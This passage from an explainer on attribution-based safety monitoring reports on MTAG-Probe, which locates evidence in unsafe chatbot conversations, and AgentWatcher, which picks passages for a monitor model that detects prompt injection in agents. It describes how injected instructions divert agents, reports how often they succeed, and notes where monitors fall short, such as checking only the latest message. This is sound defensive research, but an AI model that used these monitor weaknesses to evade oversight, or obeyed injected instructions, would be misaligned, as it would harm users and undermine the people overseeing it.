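Subramanian and colleagues' main test resembles the ablation tests used to compare baselines. They deleted 15 per cent of the user's words from each of 182 unsafe test conversations, choosing the words in several ways, and ran their own detector on what remained. In a stricter version, they also had the original chatbot regenerate its later replies. The last column covers the 99 conversations in which the chatbot's final reply was still unsafe when they reran the conversation with nothing deleted.

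| Words deleted | Detector changes to safe | New final reply is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring words from MTAG-Probe | 48.4% | 84.3% |
| Random words in the messages it selected | 44.0% | – |
| Highest-scoring messages from leave-one-out | 36.8% | – |
| Random words from anywhere | 11.2% | 49.5% |
| Words that match a list of risky terms | 1.1% | 33.5% |

Deleting random words made half of the final replies safe, probably because it garbled the request. Without that comparison, even a useless attribution method would have looked fairly successful. Deleting words on the list of risky terms did worse than random deletion, so obviously dangerous words were not what made these conversations unsafe.

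MTAG-Probe's advantage came mostly from finding the right messages. Deleting random words within those messages changed the detector's verdict nearly as often as deleting the words MTAG-Probe ranked highest. An operator could therefore show a reviewer the whole message and lose little precision. Earlier messages mattered much more than the last one. Deleting words only from the user's final message changed the verdict in 2.2 per cent of cases, so a monitor that checked only the latest request would have missed most of the evidence.

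The results depend on which model judges safety. The first judge, a language model, labelled 99 of the 182 repeated conversations unsafe, while a second labelled 51 unsafe. MTAG-Probe's deletions made 84.3 per cent of the final replies safe by either judge's standard. On conversations from another data set, its deletions changed 50.6 per cent of the unsafe verdicts from the safety classifier Llama Guard, while random deletions changed 17.7 per cent. For another classifier, ShieldGemma, the figures were 28.7 and 15.2 per cent.

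Removal tests start with conversations that someone already considers unsafe, so they do not show how the method behaves on harmless ones. Subramanian and colleagues checked this and found that MTAG-Probe highlighted at least one message in 26.6 per cent of test conversations with no known evidence, and in 42.2 per cent of the harmless conversations written to look suspicious. Ordinary language models asked to point out the evidence highlighted something in 82 to 94 per cent of the same suspicious-looking conversations.

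Suppose an operator raised an alert whenever MTAG-Probe highlighted a message, and 1 conversation in 1,000 was unsafe. With a false-alarm rate of 26.6 per cent, fewer than 4 alerts in 1,000 would be real, even if MTAG-Probe caught every unsafe conversation. Rewording the messages could also change which ones it highlighted. When Subramanian and colleagues paraphrased the user's messages, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.42.

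MTAG-Probe gives its overall verdict separately from its highlights, and an accurate verdict does not guarantee that the highlighted text explains it. Subramanian and colleagues built a version that did not let information from one message affect how it represented the others. It detected unsafe conversations slightly better than the full model, with an average precision of 97.5 per cent against 94.5. But deleting the words it highlighted changed only 17.0 per cent of verdicts, compared with 48.4 per cent for the full model.

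### Finding a passage for a second check

Legitimate and malicious inputs can both have high attributions. If a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill, the bill should determine the amount and the account number. A hidden instruction to pay a stranger would influence the agent's action in the same way. Telling the two apart requires comparing what the text says with what the user asked for, and the size of the attribution doesn't measure that.

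AgentWatcher leaves that judgement to a second language model and uses attention only to choose what it reads. It looks for prompt injection, which means instructions placed in an email, web page or document to divert an agent from the user's task. It works in four steps:

1. Run a language model on the user's task, the outside text and the agent's action, and average the attention from the action to each token of the outside text.
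2. Find the 10 neighbouring tokens with the highest average.
3. Keep these tokens with the 150 before them and the 50 after, then repeat until there are three separate passages.
4. Give the passages, the task, the action and a list of written rules to a monitor model, which gives a short reason and a verdict.

Under the rules, for example, instructions needed for the user's task do not count as an injection. The passages contain at most 630 tokens, however long the original text is. Each passage is built around a peak in attention, so no fixed boundary can cut through it. Models often gather information about a sentence at its full stop, which may be why the method keeps more text before the peak than after it.

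Wang and colleagues compared this with other ways of choosing the text. They used six sets of long documents and two kinds of injected instruction, which gives twelve tests. The table shows the average and highest share of injected instructions that still succeeded:

| Text given to the monitor model | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 48% | 89% |
| The whole text | 3.1% | 10% |
| Fixed segments chosen by log-probability | 3.4% | 6% |
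| Fixed segments chosen by average attention | 6.2% | 18% |
| Fixed segments chosen by AT2, a method that learns how to use attention | 4.3% | 12% |
| AgentWatcher's passages | 1.7% | 6% |

Most of the protection came from the monitor model. On average, it did better with the whole text than with any of the fixed segments. It did best on average with AgentWatcher's passages, but on two of the six document sets they were no better than the whole text. They were also no better on AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, where at most 1 per cent of injected instructions succeeded with either input.

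Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the other methods to fixed boundaries that split the injected instructions. The gap between average attention over fixed segments and AgentWatcher's passages fits this explanation, since both rely on the same kind of weights. But Wang and colleagues did not report separate results for split instructions, so other differences between the methods could also have contributed.

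In most of these tests, Wang and colleagues computed attention with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, instead of the agent's own model, because the operator of a commercial model usually cannot see its attention weights. At most 1 per cent of injected instructions on AgentDojo succeeded against agents based on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and other models that are no longer the most capable. Another model's attention weights cannot explain why the agent acted, but they can still help the monitor find the right passage.

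Finding a passage therefore demands much less of an attribution than deciding whether the input is bad. The method can highlight something in every harmless email, because a false alarm occurs only when the second check wrongly flags the passage. The method does need to include the harmful passage among those it selects. If it does so 95 per cent of the time and the second check recognises 90 per cent of the harmful passages it is given, the monitor will catch about 86 per cent of bad inputs.

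Rare inputs are still a problem for the second check, which is also slow. AgentWatcher took 8.2 seconds per decision on one A100 data-centre processor, so checking 100,000 inputs there would take over nine days. Wang and colleagues recommend running the check only before high-risk actions, such as using passwords or running system commands.

This saves time and makes the alerts more reliable. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 inputs lead to high-risk actions, and these include all 100 bad inputs. If the whole monitor detects 90 per cent of bad inputs and has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it will flag 90 bad inputs and 19 good ones. About 83 per cent of its alerts will be correct, instead of 8 per cent, and the checks will take under five hours. The improvement comes from choosing which actions to check, not from better attributions, and it disappears if bad inputs can cause harm through actions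 that are not on the list.
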